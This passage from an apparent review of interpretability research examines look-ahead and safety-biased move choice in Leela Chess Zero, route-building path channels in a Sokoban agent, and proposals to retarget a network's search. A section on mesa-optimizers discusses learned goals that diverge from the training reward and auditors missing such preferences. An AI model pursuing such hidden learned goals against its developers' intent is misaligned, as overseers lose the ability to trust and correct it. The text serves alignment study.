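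DreamerV2 still has to retrain its policy inside the model before its behaviour changes, so this isn't exchange in the strict sense. PlaNet comes closer, because it has no value function and searches its model using predicted rewards.

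## Look-ahead and move preferences in Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero's network plays strong chess even without its external tree search, so any planning it does without that search must happen inside its trunk. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for signs of planning in a Leela network with 15 layers and about 109 million weights. This network learned from records of games that an earlier network had played with search.

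The network is a transformer that keeps 768 activations for each of the 64 squares. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between squares, followed by a feed-forward step, which updates each square's activations separately. In the attention step, 24 attention heads (unrelated to the policy and value heads) work in parallel, each with a 64 × 64 table of weights that sets how much information each square receives from every other.

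After the last layer, the policy head scores a move using only the squares the piece leaves and lands on. The value head uses all 64 squares and outputs the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. The two heads share a trunk, but this doesn't show whether planning and evaluation are separate, since one set of units can encode separate variables.

### Three signs of look-ahead

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess website Lichess. Each has a single winning first move and a known best line for both sides. They kept about 22,500 that this network solves but a smaller, weaker Leela network does not, because simple rules of thumb probably aren't enough to solve them. In one example, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and a rook gives checkmate on h4. They count each player's turn as one move, so the rook's move is the third.

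Their first experiment works much like an interchange intervention. They made small changes to positions, such as removing a piece, and kept those that strongly affected this network's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then ran the network on the original position, replacing the activations of one square in one layer with those from the altered position. They measured the effect on the log odds of the correct move, $\log(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives that move.

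In layer 10, replacing the activations on the third move's landing square (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. By comparison, the largest effect among 61 other squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

Their second piece of evidence is L12H12, an attention head in layer 12 that often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Zeroing the one attention weight that controls this transfer reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights had a much smaller effect.

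Other attention heads follow the way a particular piece moves. If the third move is a rook move, for example, the "rook heads" could compute what the rook would attack from its new square. On puzzles whose best line continues past the third move, Jenner and colleagues blocked the heads matching the moved piece from carrying information out of that square. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles.

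Finally, they trained a probe to predict the third move's landing square from the activations. The probe was 92% accurate after layer 12, compared with 15% on a network with random weights. The activations therefore contain the landing square of the network's move after next, at least in puzzles that it solves and that have a single clear line.

Jenner discussed the weak points in the evidence for look-ahead with Filan in the interview *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*. The probe alone would only be suggestive. Subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often harms the network's play, but so do random changes. The interventions are more robust, but connecting them to look-ahead takes some interpretation, and in some puzzles they have almost no effect. Jenner's team also had not shown that adding a vector from the probe could make the network choose a different move.

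### One line or several

Search compares possible futures, so look-ahead along one line does not count as search. Jenner and colleagues say they did not test whether the network makes such comparisons. Jenner told Filan that the network might start from an attractive future, such as a checkmate, and find the move that sets it up, or it might consider several first moves and rate each by what could follow.

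An informal test used a few positions where either of two first moves starts a mating attack. Intervening on one of the moves left the network's evaluation high. Intervening on both lowered it by more than the two separate effects combined, which is what one would expect if the evaluation took the better of the two lines, as minimax does. The test was never published or developed into a full experiment, so it is only weak evidence.

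Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested this more systematically on 609 puzzles in which the network gives two first moves a probability of about one half each. Disrupting the third move's landing square in one line often raised the probability of the first move in the other line. This could happen without the network comparing the lines in its trunk, because the policy head's probabilities add up to 1, so anything that lowers one move's score raises the other's share. But the result suggests that each first move's score depends on its own follow-up and that the network processes two lines in a single pass, which would be search in a minimal sense.

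Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, which become fainter with distance. The mechanism depends on the type of line. L12H12 matters most when the opponent captures the first piece where it lands and the next move goes to a different square, and it matters more if the line ends in checkmate. L12H17, another head in the same layer, is more active in lines without checkmate. So the heads that carry look-ahead information behave differently depending on how a line ends. Cruz acknowledges that these experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

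### Reading a move out of every layer

Even if the network looks ahead, it may not play the move that its look-ahead supports. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) tests this on the same network using the logit lens, which shows the move the network would choose if its computation stopped early. The method replaces the later layers' contributions with zero, keeps those layers' rescaling steps, and passes the result to the policy head, which gives a full set of move probabilities for every layer.

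The layers' choices make sense as chess. In one puzzle, the readout starts with queen moves, changes to greedy captures in the early layers, then to a check in layer 9 and a quiet rook move in layer 12. The final output gives the correct knight sacrifice 88%. Playing strength also rises with depth. In a tournament among the readouts, the one after layer 5 was rated 993, the one after layer 11 was rated 1,117, and the complete network was rated 2,268. (The layers are numbered from 0 to 14.)

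Sandmann and colleagues found many "forgotten puzzles," where the correct first move is the network's top choice after some intermediate layer but not in the final output. They filtered the Lichess puzzles much as Jenner and colleagues had, and also required the network to assign more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier moves have been played. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles. The same basic filter produced 23,601 puzzles that the network solves.

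In 87% of the lost puzzles the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68% the network plays a quiet move instead. Nearly half of the lines end in checkmate.

### Does look-ahead still work in the lost puzzles?

The early layers favor captures, and 78% of the solutions to the lost puzzles are captures, so an intermediate layer could pick the right move by accident. The filtering makes this less likely, because the weaker network gave every solution less than 5% probability. Sandmann and colleagues ran a better test by repeating the look-ahead experiments on the lost puzzles.

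The results for lost puzzles were similar to those for solved puzzles, though somewhat weaker. The third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers. The single L12H12 weight had a larger effect than the other 4,095 combined in 62% of cases. The probe reached 79%, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Look-ahead was present in 86% of the 5,597 lost puzzles usable for this test, by the paper's criterion, which compares the third move's landing square with a random square.

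Look-ahead can be present without being the reason the correct move ranked first. One test of this used the 2,068 puzzles where look-ahead was present and the correct move was still the top choice after layer 13, the second-to-last layer. Cutting the L12H12 weight displaced the correct move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when all the other weights in that head were cut instead. Cutting both the L12H12 weight and the corresponding weight in a layer 13 head raised the figure to 44.4%.

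These figures are lower bounds, because information about the third move can reach the first move's square by other routes. They show that look-ahead produced the solution in a substantial share of these puzzles. In the rest, a simpler feature may still have ranked the correct move first.

### What the two heads say about the same puzzle

One lost puzzle has a winning rook sacrifice on g4. The policy columns show the probabilities after three layers, and the last column shows the value head's estimate when the network processes the position after each move.

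| Move | Policy after layer 10 | After layer 13 | Final policy | Chance of winning after the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rook takes on g4 (correct) | 88.0% | 61.0% | 12.1% | 97.9% |
| Rook to f1 | 2.0% | 16.9% | 40.4% | 0.8% |
| Rook to h1 | 0.9% | 5.0% | 23.0% | 0.9% |

The network moves the rook to f1, although its value head rates the resulting position as probably lost. In 97.0% of the lost puzzles, the value head gives a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the network's own choice.

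The conflict between the heads is only apparent, because the value head's estimates come from separate passes, each of which starts with the move already on the board. At the puzzle position itself, the value head also fails to detect the win. For the lost puzzles, it estimates on average a 21.6% chance of winning, 42.1% of drawing and 36.3% of losing, compared with a 63.0% chance of winning for solved puzzles.

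The two heads are in fact fairly consistent. If the value head estimates how well the policy head's own moves would do, the value of a position $s$ should be the average over those moves:

$$V(s)=\sum_m \pi(m|s)\,V(s_m),$$

where $\pi(m|s)$ is the policy head's probability for move $m$ and $s_m$ is the position after it. In the lost puzzles, the right-hand side gives an average chance of winning of 23.0%, close to the direct estimate of 21.6%. More than half of it comes from the correct move, which has an average probability of 16.9% and leads to a 75.7% chance of winning, for a contribution of about 12.8 points.

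In a single pass, the outputs of both the value head and the policy head fail to indicate the win. With one more pass per move, the value head would usually rate the sacrifice above the move the network plays.

### Steering against safe play

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers prefer safe moves. To measure this, they took terms from the hand-written evaluation in Stockfish 8, such as the safety of one's own king or the opponent's threats. For each term $c$ and layer $\ell$, they calculated how much the layer's preferred moves would change it on average:

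$$\Delta c_\ell=\sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\big(c(s_m)-c(s)\big).$$

A layer's king-safety score is the average change in king safety across moves, weighted by the probability the layer gives each move. For example, if a sacrifice lowers king safety by 0.5 pawns and a quiet move raises it by 0.1, a layer that gives them 60% and 40% scores −0.26, while one that gives them 20% and 80% scores −0.02. On 10,000 positions from ordinary engine games, the late layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats, while earlier layers put more weight on attacking.

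To test whether this preference causes the losses, they steered the network. They found the direction of change in a layer's activations that would most increase the final policy's preference for a given term, averaged over ordinary positions, and added a multiple of that vector to the activations on every square. A negative multiple weakens the network's preference for that term.

The best setting reduced the weight on the opponent's threats after layer 13. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the share solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. The researchers chose the steering strength on half of the puzzles and measured the result on the other half, across 200 random splits. With a fixed strength, the steered network solved 519 more puzzles but failed 129 that the unsteered network had solved. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the lost puzzles in the larger collection, excluding the few also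 in the general set. Steering with random vectors did much worse.

The setting also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved. These puzzles had no correct earlier choice to restore, so steering does more than remove an override. It makes the network favor riskier moves, which helps on puzzles because their solutions are so often sacrifices. The improvement is good evidence that a preference for safety keeps the network from solving these puzzles. It doesn't show that the steered network would play better in ordinary games, where caution is usually right.

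Steering also works in the early layers. With more weight on the weakness of the opponent's king after layer 2, the network solved 92.1% of the general puzzles, though it failed more of the puzzles it had solved without steering. For the 240 lost puzzles that this recovered, the readouts of the intermediate layers stayed close to those of the unsteered network. About three quarters of the gain in the correct move's log odds came in the final layer.

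### Would training have asked for the safe move?

The policy head is trained to match the visit counts of a search rather than to solve puzzles. If the search would have chosen the quiet moves, the network would be doing what it was trained to do. Sandmann and colleagues checked this by running Leela's training search, with its original settings, on every lost puzzle. The correct move received 93.1% of the visits on average and the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles.

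The training target would therefore have favoured the solution if these positions had occurred in training, which they probably did not. The readout after layer 13 matched this target better than the final output did in 77.5% of the lost puzzles, but in only 7.3% of the solved ones. The final layer usually helps, but its preferences fail on rare positions where the safe move is wrong.

External search also corrects the problem because it runs the value head on the position after the sacrifice. The table shows how often Leela's engine plays the correct first move, depending on how many positions it is allowed to search and which layer supplies the policy.

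| Puzzles | Policy from | 1 position | 8 | 32 | 128 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost | final layer | 0% | 53.7% | 78.3% | 92.0% | 97.8% |
| Lost | layer 13 | 43.7% | 75.3% | 86.4% | 94.8% | 98.6% |
| Solved | final layer | 100% | 99.98% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 100% |
| Solved | layer 13 | 76.7% | 98.6% | 99.6% | 99.9% | 99.97% |

The final layer's policy makes the engine slower to find the sacrifice, just as an old policy head would slow AlphaZero's search after a change of goal. Here, searching a few hundred positions is usually enough to overcome this.

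### How far the two come apart

These experiments give some support to a split between search and evaluation. The network can represent a winning line, and that line can affect the correct move's score, while a preference for safe play determines which move the network chooses. Changing that preference changes the move. The layer 2 experiment provides the strongest evidence, because the final choice changed while the intermediate readouts hardly did. Causal independence would predict this result, at least for small changes to one preference. The evidence is indirect, though, because the readouts show move choices and not the look-ahead itself.

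But the look-ahead in these experiments already includes evaluation. Jenner and colleagues trained their probe to find the third move of the best line, and Cruz's alternative lines also start with strong moves. In the example with the knight, a rook has many possible moves after the pawn captures, and the activations single out the one that gives checkmate. The network must have scored that move, or recognised it as good, before its late layers applied their preference for safety. So Leela seems to have at least two evaluations, one that helps to select the lines it represents and another that favours cautious moves. The steering experiments adjust the second and tell us little about whether the first can be separated from the look-ahead.

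This matters for larger changes of goal, such as a developer wanting the network to lose. The network would then need to represent lines in which it puts its own pieces in danger. The lines researchers have decoded are ones that a player trying to win would choose, so they would be of little use. Successor features have a similar problem when the reward weights change.

The researchers also chose the name "safety." They derived the steering vectors from the network's output and Stockfish's evaluation terms, so the vectors would exist even if the network had no variable for threats or king safety. Steering with several other terms also helped, though less. Sandmann and colleagues tested whether the safety terms just stand for types of move, such as captures and checks. A term's link to move types explained part of its effect, but steering against the opponent's threats worked better than that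 link predicted. The network seems to have a preference related to risk, but the boundaries of that preference may not match those of Stockfish's terms.

Lost puzzles also appear in Leela networks of other sizes, but Sandmann and colleagues ran the look-ahead and steering experiments on only one network, which is smaller than the newer BT4 according to *Beyond Search-Imitation*. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* reports parallel reasoning in Leela that fits the design of its policy head. This would be compatible with Cruz's finding about alternative lines. Nobody has yet described how the layers produce the preference for safety. In 63.4% of the lost puzzles, the correct move still ranks first after the last attention step, so much of the override happens in the final feed-forward step. That narrows down where to look, but ablating the step would not prove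 that it holds an evaluation module.

Testing whether Leela's evaluation can be replaced would require more than making its play more or less cautious. Researchers could steer it towards a goal that calls for different third moves, such as trading queens as soon as possible, and then repeat the probe and the activation swaps. If the evaluation were replaceable, the activations on the third move's landing square would now represent the move that best serves the new goal. If the network only chose differently among the futures it already represented, the probe would keep finding the old winning line.

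## Plans and values in a network that plays Sokoban

The experiments on Leela show that its network represents later moves, but not how its layers compute them. Researchers know much more about a smaller network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. They can read its plans from individual activations and see in its weights how the plans grow.

A Sokoban level is a grid of floor and wall squares with some boxes and an equal number of targets. The player has to push every box onto a target but can't pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make the level unsolvable. The levels in these experiments have four boxes and a playable area of 8 × 8 squares.

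Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained an agent with four rewards: +10 for solving a level, +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, and −0.1 for every step. They also discounted rewards by a factor of 0.97 per step. The step penalty and the discount both make shorter solutions worth more. Suppose the last box can reach its target by a route of 7 pushes or one of 13. If we ignore the steps needed to walk around the box at corners, the short route is worth about 8.5 points at the start and the long one about 6.5.

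### Why extra thinking time helps

The network's design comes from *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019), which tested whether an agent could learn to plan without a transition model or search code. The network has three layers of 32 channels, and each channel holds one activation per square of the board. To update a square, a layer applies small filters of weights, called kernels, to that square and its eight neighbours. The three layers run three times before every move, and their activations carry over to the next move. After the third pass, a policy head and a value head take the result as input.

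Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. In one test, they gave the agent more time to think by starting each level with up to ten steps in which its actions had no effect. This raised the share of medium-difficulty levels it solved by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network did not improve.

The 2024 study found a similar gain of 4.7% with six thinking steps. In the levels that the agent solved only with thinking steps, it otherwise pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early, which can block the remaining boxes. With more time, the network completes more of its plan before the agent pushes any boxes.

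The agent also learned to gain some of this thinking time itself, by sometimes walking in a circle without moving a box, even though every step carries a penalty of 0.1. Most of these circles start within the first five steps, and six forced thinking steps eliminated about three quarters of the early ones. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained versions with a "wait" action that had a smaller penalty than a move. These agents replaced many of the circles with waiting, so the step penalty affects how the agent spends its time.

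### Reading the plan with probes

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained their own network of this design and used linear probes to look for its plan. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each could also predict that this would never happen. A probe given only the 32 activations at one square in one layer did far better than a probe given the board. Adding the activations of the neighbouring squares hardly helped, so the network seems to store its plan for each square in the activations at that square.

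When the predictions are drawn as arrows on the board, they usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grow at once, from both ends, and they become more accurate over five thinking steps. In some levels, the network first represents a direct route that is blocked, then replaces it with a longer one.

To test whether the agent follows these plans, Bush and colleagues made 200 levels, each with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's "never" vector to the squares of the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

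| Edited plan | Success, depending on the layer | Success with random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own route | 90% to 99% | 28% to 34% |
| The route of a box | 56% to 81% | 4% to 32% |

Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. The probes and interventions provide strong evidence that the network forms plans and that these plans influence its actions. The evidence for evaluation is weaker, since it consists of examples in which the network drops a bad route. These examples don't show whether the network drops the route because of a score, or what that score would be.

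### How the network builds a route

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) describes the mechanism in the network from the 2024 study. The researchers found that single channels hold the plan, so no probe is needed to read it.

1. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 are "path channels". A high activation in a "push right" channel at some square means that a box on that square will move right. A route that goes down twice and then right twice appears as two active squares in a "down" channel and two in a "right" channel. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later moves, so one square can hold two pushes planned for different times.
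2. Kernels that read the board activate squares next to the boxes, the targets and the agent. These are the first pieces of possible routes.
3. Extension kernels lengthen each piece. In a "right" channel, a forward kernel copies the activation one square to the right and a backward kernel copies it one square to the left. Other kernels, with smaller weights, turn corners. Routes therefore grow forward from boxes and backward from targets, and they tend to go straight until something stops them.
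4. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations. The extension kernels spread these along a route just as they spread positive ones, which erases the route from its blocked end.
5. At each square, the short-term channels for different directions inhibit one another. The strongest direction suppresses the others, so one route remains.
6. The channels for the agent's own movement copy the routes of the boxes and add the walk to reach each box. Eight further channels pick out the next move and pass it to the policy head.

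As a made-up example of the inhibition, suppose a box has two possible routes, one that starts downwards, with activation 0.60, and one that starts to the right, with activation 0.55. Each round doubles both activations and subtracts the other's previous value from each. The activations are 0.65 and 0.50 after one round, and 0.80 and 0.35 after two. After three rounds, the rightward route's activation is below zero and that route disappears, leaving only the route that started with slightly higher activation.

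Pruning works as a form of backtracking. In one level that Taufeeque and colleagues built, a route growing backward from the target reaches a fork, goes straight on, turns at a wall and runs into a dead end. The negative activation at the dead end spreads back toward the fork and weakens the first branch. The other branch then becomes active and connects to the box. When the team forced the activations at the dead end to be positive, the network joined the two halves of the route through the wall.

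They repeated this kind of edit on 512 levels, in places where a neighbouring negative activation seemed to be erasing a route. The edit stopped the erasure in 85.1% of cases for the long-term channels but only 48.9% for the short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to negative activations that serve other purposes in the short-term channels, such as inhibition between directions. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't separate those activations from the ones that erase routes.

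### Testing the account

To test whether the path channels hold the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues set each channel's previous activations to zero, so that it kept nothing from earlier steps and the network had to recompute it from the current board. Doing this to the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing it to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. To control for the difference in group size, they also tried random sets of 37 path channels, and the drop was still 41.3%.

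They also edited activations in 10,000 positions and measured how often the agent took the move that the edit called for.

| What they edited | Agent took the intended move |
|---|---|
| Channels that spread the next move over the board | 99.7% |
| Channels that pick out the next move | 98.9% |
| Box and agent path channels together | 88.1% |
| Box path channels | 86.3% |
| Agent path channels | 53.2% |
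| Probe for box movement (2024) | 82.5% |
| Probe for agent movement (2024) | 20.7% |

The first two rows are unsurprising, because those channels feed almost directly into the policy head. The 86.3% for the box channels is the important result, because these channels hold routes rather than just the next move. The agent's own path channels may score lower because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included all positions.

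The researchers found the same structures in four more networks trained from different random starting weights, although the inhibition pattern was clear in most but not all of them. Their account doesn't explain how the agent switches between boxes, or why a slight change to an obstacle or to the agent's position can alter the chosen route.

### The strength of a route as its value

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the path channels hold more than a plan, and compare their activations to a Q function, which scores actions. Targets anchor positive activations and obstacles produce negative ones. The extension kernels carry both along a route, as a learning algorithm might pass rewards back to earlier states. The network then picks the direction with the highest activation. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues more cautiously call this "sort of a value function" in *Reverse-engineering a neural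 network that plans*, the slides for their conference talk.

The comparison is reasonable up to a point. In the backtracking example, a wall at a distant square changes the strength of a choice several pushes earlier, as it should if that strength is a value. But an ordinary Q function for this game would also reflect the step cost and the discount, so a route of 13 pushes should have a lower value at the box than a route of 7. Taufeeque and colleagues report that the activations don't appear to contain any such penalty for length.

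The agent normally takes the shorter route anyway, because that route connects first. A kernel moves an activation only one square at a time. If a route grows from both ends at one square per round, a gap of 7 squares closes in 4 rounds and a gap of 13 in 7 rounds. The short route's activation at the box therefore rises first, and the inhibition then removes the long route.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on a level with routes of these two lengths. They edited the network's initial hidden state so that it already represented both routes up to two squares short of the target. The network completed both and chose the longer one, because its last stretch was straight and reached the target with a higher activation. When the researchers left three squares missing from the long route and two from the short one, the network chose the short one. It therefore chose whichever route was completed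 first or more strongly, regardless of length.

This is only one hand-built level, and another of their results complicates the claim that the activations ignore length. On boards of 40 × 40 squares, the activations fade as a route gets longer, and the unmodified network can't extend a plan beyond about 10 to 15 squares. This fading works somewhat like a discount. It may be too weak to matter on the small boards used in training, and it didn't decide the test with two routes. Still, it is safer to say that the activations hold no length penalty that decides between routes than to say that they don't encode length at all.

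Information about length is also available elsewhere in the network. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that the value head estimates the remaining reward by counting active squares in the path channels, which would make it sensitive to the number of steps left. If they are right, the network uses the finished plan to compute the penalty for a long route, after it has chosen between routes.

The preference for short routes is thus a by-product of the search finishing them first. It probably also comes partly from the architecture, since any network with such small kernels has to spread information gradually. Training the same network with no step cost or discount would help show how much of the preference comes from the reward. If the agent still took the short route, its preference would be poor evidence that it had learned to value short routes.

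The usual ways of editing an evaluation don't work on a preference of this kind. In the hand-written chess program, a programmer who wants longer games can change a number or reverse a sign. The Sokoban network has no such number, so someone would have to alter how fast routes grow. A change meant to improve the search could also alter the preference. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the kernels that update the hidden state by 1.2, the network could solve a zig-zag level on boards of up to 25 × 25 squares instead of 15 × 15. The same kernels determine which route arrives first and how strongly, so the scaled network may also choose differently between routes that the original could already complete.

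### The five senses of a split

Sokoban is a useful case for the five senses of "separate", because so much of the mechanism is known.

The network doesn't have separate parts for search and evaluation. A single activation in a path channel marks a push and gives its strength, and the same extension kernels carry both. These kernels also contain much of the transition model, since copying an activation one square to the right matches how pushing right moves a box. MuZero learns its transition model and its evaluation as separate functions. The closest thing to a separate evaluator in the Sokoban network is a group of eight channels that mostly mark the targets, but they don't compare routes.

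The network has separate variables for plans and values only in a limited sense. The plan can be read from which channels are active at which squares, and its strength from how active they are. The strength can rise from 0.6 to 0.9 while the plan stays the same, but if it falls to zero, the planned push disappears too, just as a vector of length zero has no angle. The strength is also local to each square, and in the 2024 study, a value for each whole plan could not be found with a probe. The preference for short routes isn't a variable in the activations.

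Generating routes is causally independent of choosing between them, but not of scoring them. In a level with two equally good routes, Taufeeque and colleagues removed the kernels through which the "down" and "right" channels inhibit each other, and both routes stayed active. But a negative activation at a wall both lowers a route's score and marks a move as impossible. The edit that made this activation positive therefore produced a route that no box could follow. An edit that changed only the evaluation would have made the network prefer a different possible route.

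The network's way of scoring routes mostly cannot be exchanged for another. The network accepts new positions for the targets, and Bush and colleagues found that it forms plans on levels with extra boxes and targets, but those positions are part of the input. Making the agent take the longest route, or stay out of one corridor, would require a new rule for scoring routes, and the network has no place to supply one.

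The interventions by Bush and colleagues do not amount to exchange, even though they made the agent take a longer route. The experimenters had picked that route themselves and had to suppress the short one again at every step. In the 2024 study, when the researchers stopped forcing a bad plan on the network, it usually formed a better one and followed it. The edits changed the plan but left in place the process that had produced the original, so the network could replace the edited plan.

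Like every system, the network can be described as an evaluation plus a planner, and here there are two natural ways to do so. In the first, the evaluation penalizes every step and the planner compares complete routes. In the second, the evaluation treats all valid routes as equally good and the planner takes the first one it completes. Both descriptions predict the same route in most ordinary levels. The results of editing the hidden state support the second description, but an observer who could only watch the agent play might never see a case where the two differ.

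### Is it a mesa-optimizer?

Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" in 2019 for a learned system that itself optimises for a goal. Training selects such a system for its results, so the worry is that its goal might differ from the training reward. FAR.AI's 2024 post *Pacing Outside the Box* applied the term to the Sokoban network. The 2025 paper goes further and presents the network as proof that mesa-optimizers that act in an environment exist. It identifies the planning process as the optimiser and the path activations as the learned value function, and says this function differs harmlessly from the reward by leaving out the step cost.

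There is a good case that the network searches. It generates several routes at once, drops the ones that fail, chooses among the rest, and does better with more time. Taufeeque and colleagues say that a search algorithm needs a representation of states, a transition model, a rule for what to explore next and a value function, and they identify something in the network for each. In their slides, they define search as an algorithm that considers many plans and picks the best by some criterion, and the network seems to fit that definition.

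The same group's 2024 study concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not perform search, defined as generating plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the plan with the highest value. The study found no values for competing plans, and the benefit of thinking time did not correspond to how many positions a standard search algorithm had to examine. The 2025 paper found competing routes and a mechanism that chooses between them. But the mechanism compares the routes' strengths at a square, and these depend on which route arrived first, how straight it was and its direction. When two routes are otherwise equal, the weights make "down" stronger than "right". The claim that the strongest route is "the best by the network's criterion" is therefore true almost by definition, since the criterion is whatever makes a route strongest.

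The range of goals is also narrow. *A Recurrent CNN Finds Maze Paths by Filling Dead Ends*, a post about the maze-solving network that led to the Sokoban research, calls that network "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points in a maze. The post adds that the network is not very useful for studying more capable mesa-optimizers, since it can pursue so few goals. The Sokoban network has a richer task, but its goal is still always to connect boxes to targets. It can fairly be said to have learned a search algorithm, but it is much less clear whether it has a goal of its own that it could keep while its abilities changed.

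Comparing the network's goal with its training reward assumes that the goal can be read separately from the search. If the goal is only what the path activations express, it doesn't depend on route length and so differs from the reward, but if it includes everything that affects the choice of route, it favors short routes, as the reward does. An auditor who inspected only the value-like activations would report a mismatch that rarely shows in the agent's play. They would also miss any harmful preference that, like the preference for short routes, arose from the order in which the search completes its plans.

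## Measuring separation by degree

The Sokoban network is separable in some senses and not in others. A useful scale of separability has to specify the class of maps or edits it allows, because with unrestricted maps even a table of four moves contains separate variables. It also needs a baseline for chance, because shuffled copies of some networks were easier to cut into clusters than the networks themselves. Finally, its scores should predict the effect of changing one part, since a probe can read a variable that the rest of the network does not use.

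Researchers have tried two kinds of measurement that could meet these requirements. Some change a network's goal and see how much of its behaviour changes to match. Others vary the situation and the goal, record the network's activations, and measure how much the two effects on those activations overlap.

### Retargeting the search

In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed making AI systems safe by replacing their goals directly. He assumes that training produces a general-purpose search process inside the network that can pursue many different targets. He also assumes that the network has an internal concept for something its developers want, such as "what the user intends". With very good interpretability tools, researchers would find the search process and the concept, then make the concept the target of the search.

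Developers would then not have to worry that training had produced an unintended goal, though they would still have to choose a good one. Wentworth expects they would have to express the target in the network's own concepts and repeat the operation during training, while the search is still forming. He doesn't consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence. His later research agenda, *The Plan* (2023), still includes the method, after a first step of clearing up basic confusions about agency and abstraction.

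Critics mostly doubted that networks will contain such a search. One argued that a system might choose the best of ten plans, or a million, but do most of its work in deciding which plans to propose. Replacing the target would then change only the final choice, as with the hospital planner that chooses among a language model's proposals.

The same critic raised the problem of heuristics, the rules of thumb that save a search from trying everything. A\*, a standard algorithm for finding the shortest route, always extends the route with the lowest sum of distance covered and estimated distance remaining. The estimate depends on the goal, so it has to change when the goal does. Wentworth replied that a system can generate estimates by dropping some of the problem's constraints. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance. If the target moves from a square 3 columns and 4 rows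 away to one 6 columns and 8 rows away, the same rule changes the estimate from 5 to 10 without any retraining.

Another critic used Stockfish as a counterexample. Its search could be retargeted to maximise the largest number of pawns it ever has, but its heuristics for recognising winning moves would no longer help, and its tables of solved endgames would be useless. This critic expects such heuristics to multiply a system's speed, so a retargeted system would lose to specialised ones. Others replied that the dangerous systems will be general ones, which can't depend too heavily on heuristics for a single goal. They also argued that an inefficient retargeted system could still be good enough if developers retargeted all the relevant systems.

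The game-playing networks support the critics. AlphaZero's policy head and MuZero's transition model both work best for the goal they were trained on. But each program had only one goal, and Wentworth's proposal is about systems that have had to handle many. Like Carlsmith, he points to people, who can take on arbitrary new tasks. He concedes that most people act from habit most of the time, and that a person whose search had one fixed target would be very unlike a normal human. His critic doubted that anyone could retarget an adult human even with full access to the brain. So they disagree largely about how much of a general system's competence comes from search and how much from habits tuned to its past goals.

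### The smallest edit that changes the goal

One suggestion, from an online discussion of how to find goals in networks, is to define a goal as the smallest set of parameters that must change for the network to pursue a meaningfully different objective without losing capability. A construction company is easy to retarget, because new drawings lead it to build a different house. A ball at the edge of an inverted cone is hard to retarget, because it comes to rest elsewhere only if someone reshapes the whole cone. The fraction of parameters that must change would then be a rough measure of how much of an optimiser the system is, with smaller fractions indicating stronger optimisers.

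"Without any loss of capability" needs a standard of comparison. If $J$ is the average score on the new goal, a natural measure is

$$R=\frac{J_{\text{edited}}-J_{\text{original}}}{J_{\text{retrained}}-J_{\text{original}}},$$

where the retrained network has had thorough training on the new goal. If the original network scores 2, the retrained one 10 and the edited one 8, then $R$ is 0.75. The size of an edit is informative only together with the $R$ that it achieves.

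The answer also depends on how one counts an edit. Consider again the layer that follows the plan-and-value code and outputs $3p+v$ and $3p-v$. To reverse the sign of the value and keep the plan, someone has to change its weights as follows:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}-1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

All four weights change, so this layer is as hard to retarget as the cone if we count the weights changed. But the added matrix has rank one, meaning that it acts along a single direction, so the edit is as small as possible if we measure its rank. A reply to the original suggestion made the same point about neurons, noting that researchers who edit facts in language models make low-rank changes to the weights instead of changing individual neurons.

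### Moving the cheese

The best-known retargeting experiment is in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023). It used a network with 3.5 million weights that other researchers had trained to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 area at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right.

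About halfway through the network, a layer has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid. By inspecting the activations, Mini and colleagues found 11 channels that are active at the position of the cheese. To test these channels, they replaced their activations with those from a different maze and checked whether the network's most likely action changed at the square where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split. Across 200 mazes, the action changed in 40% when the cheese was somewhere else in the second maze and in 11% when it was in the same place.

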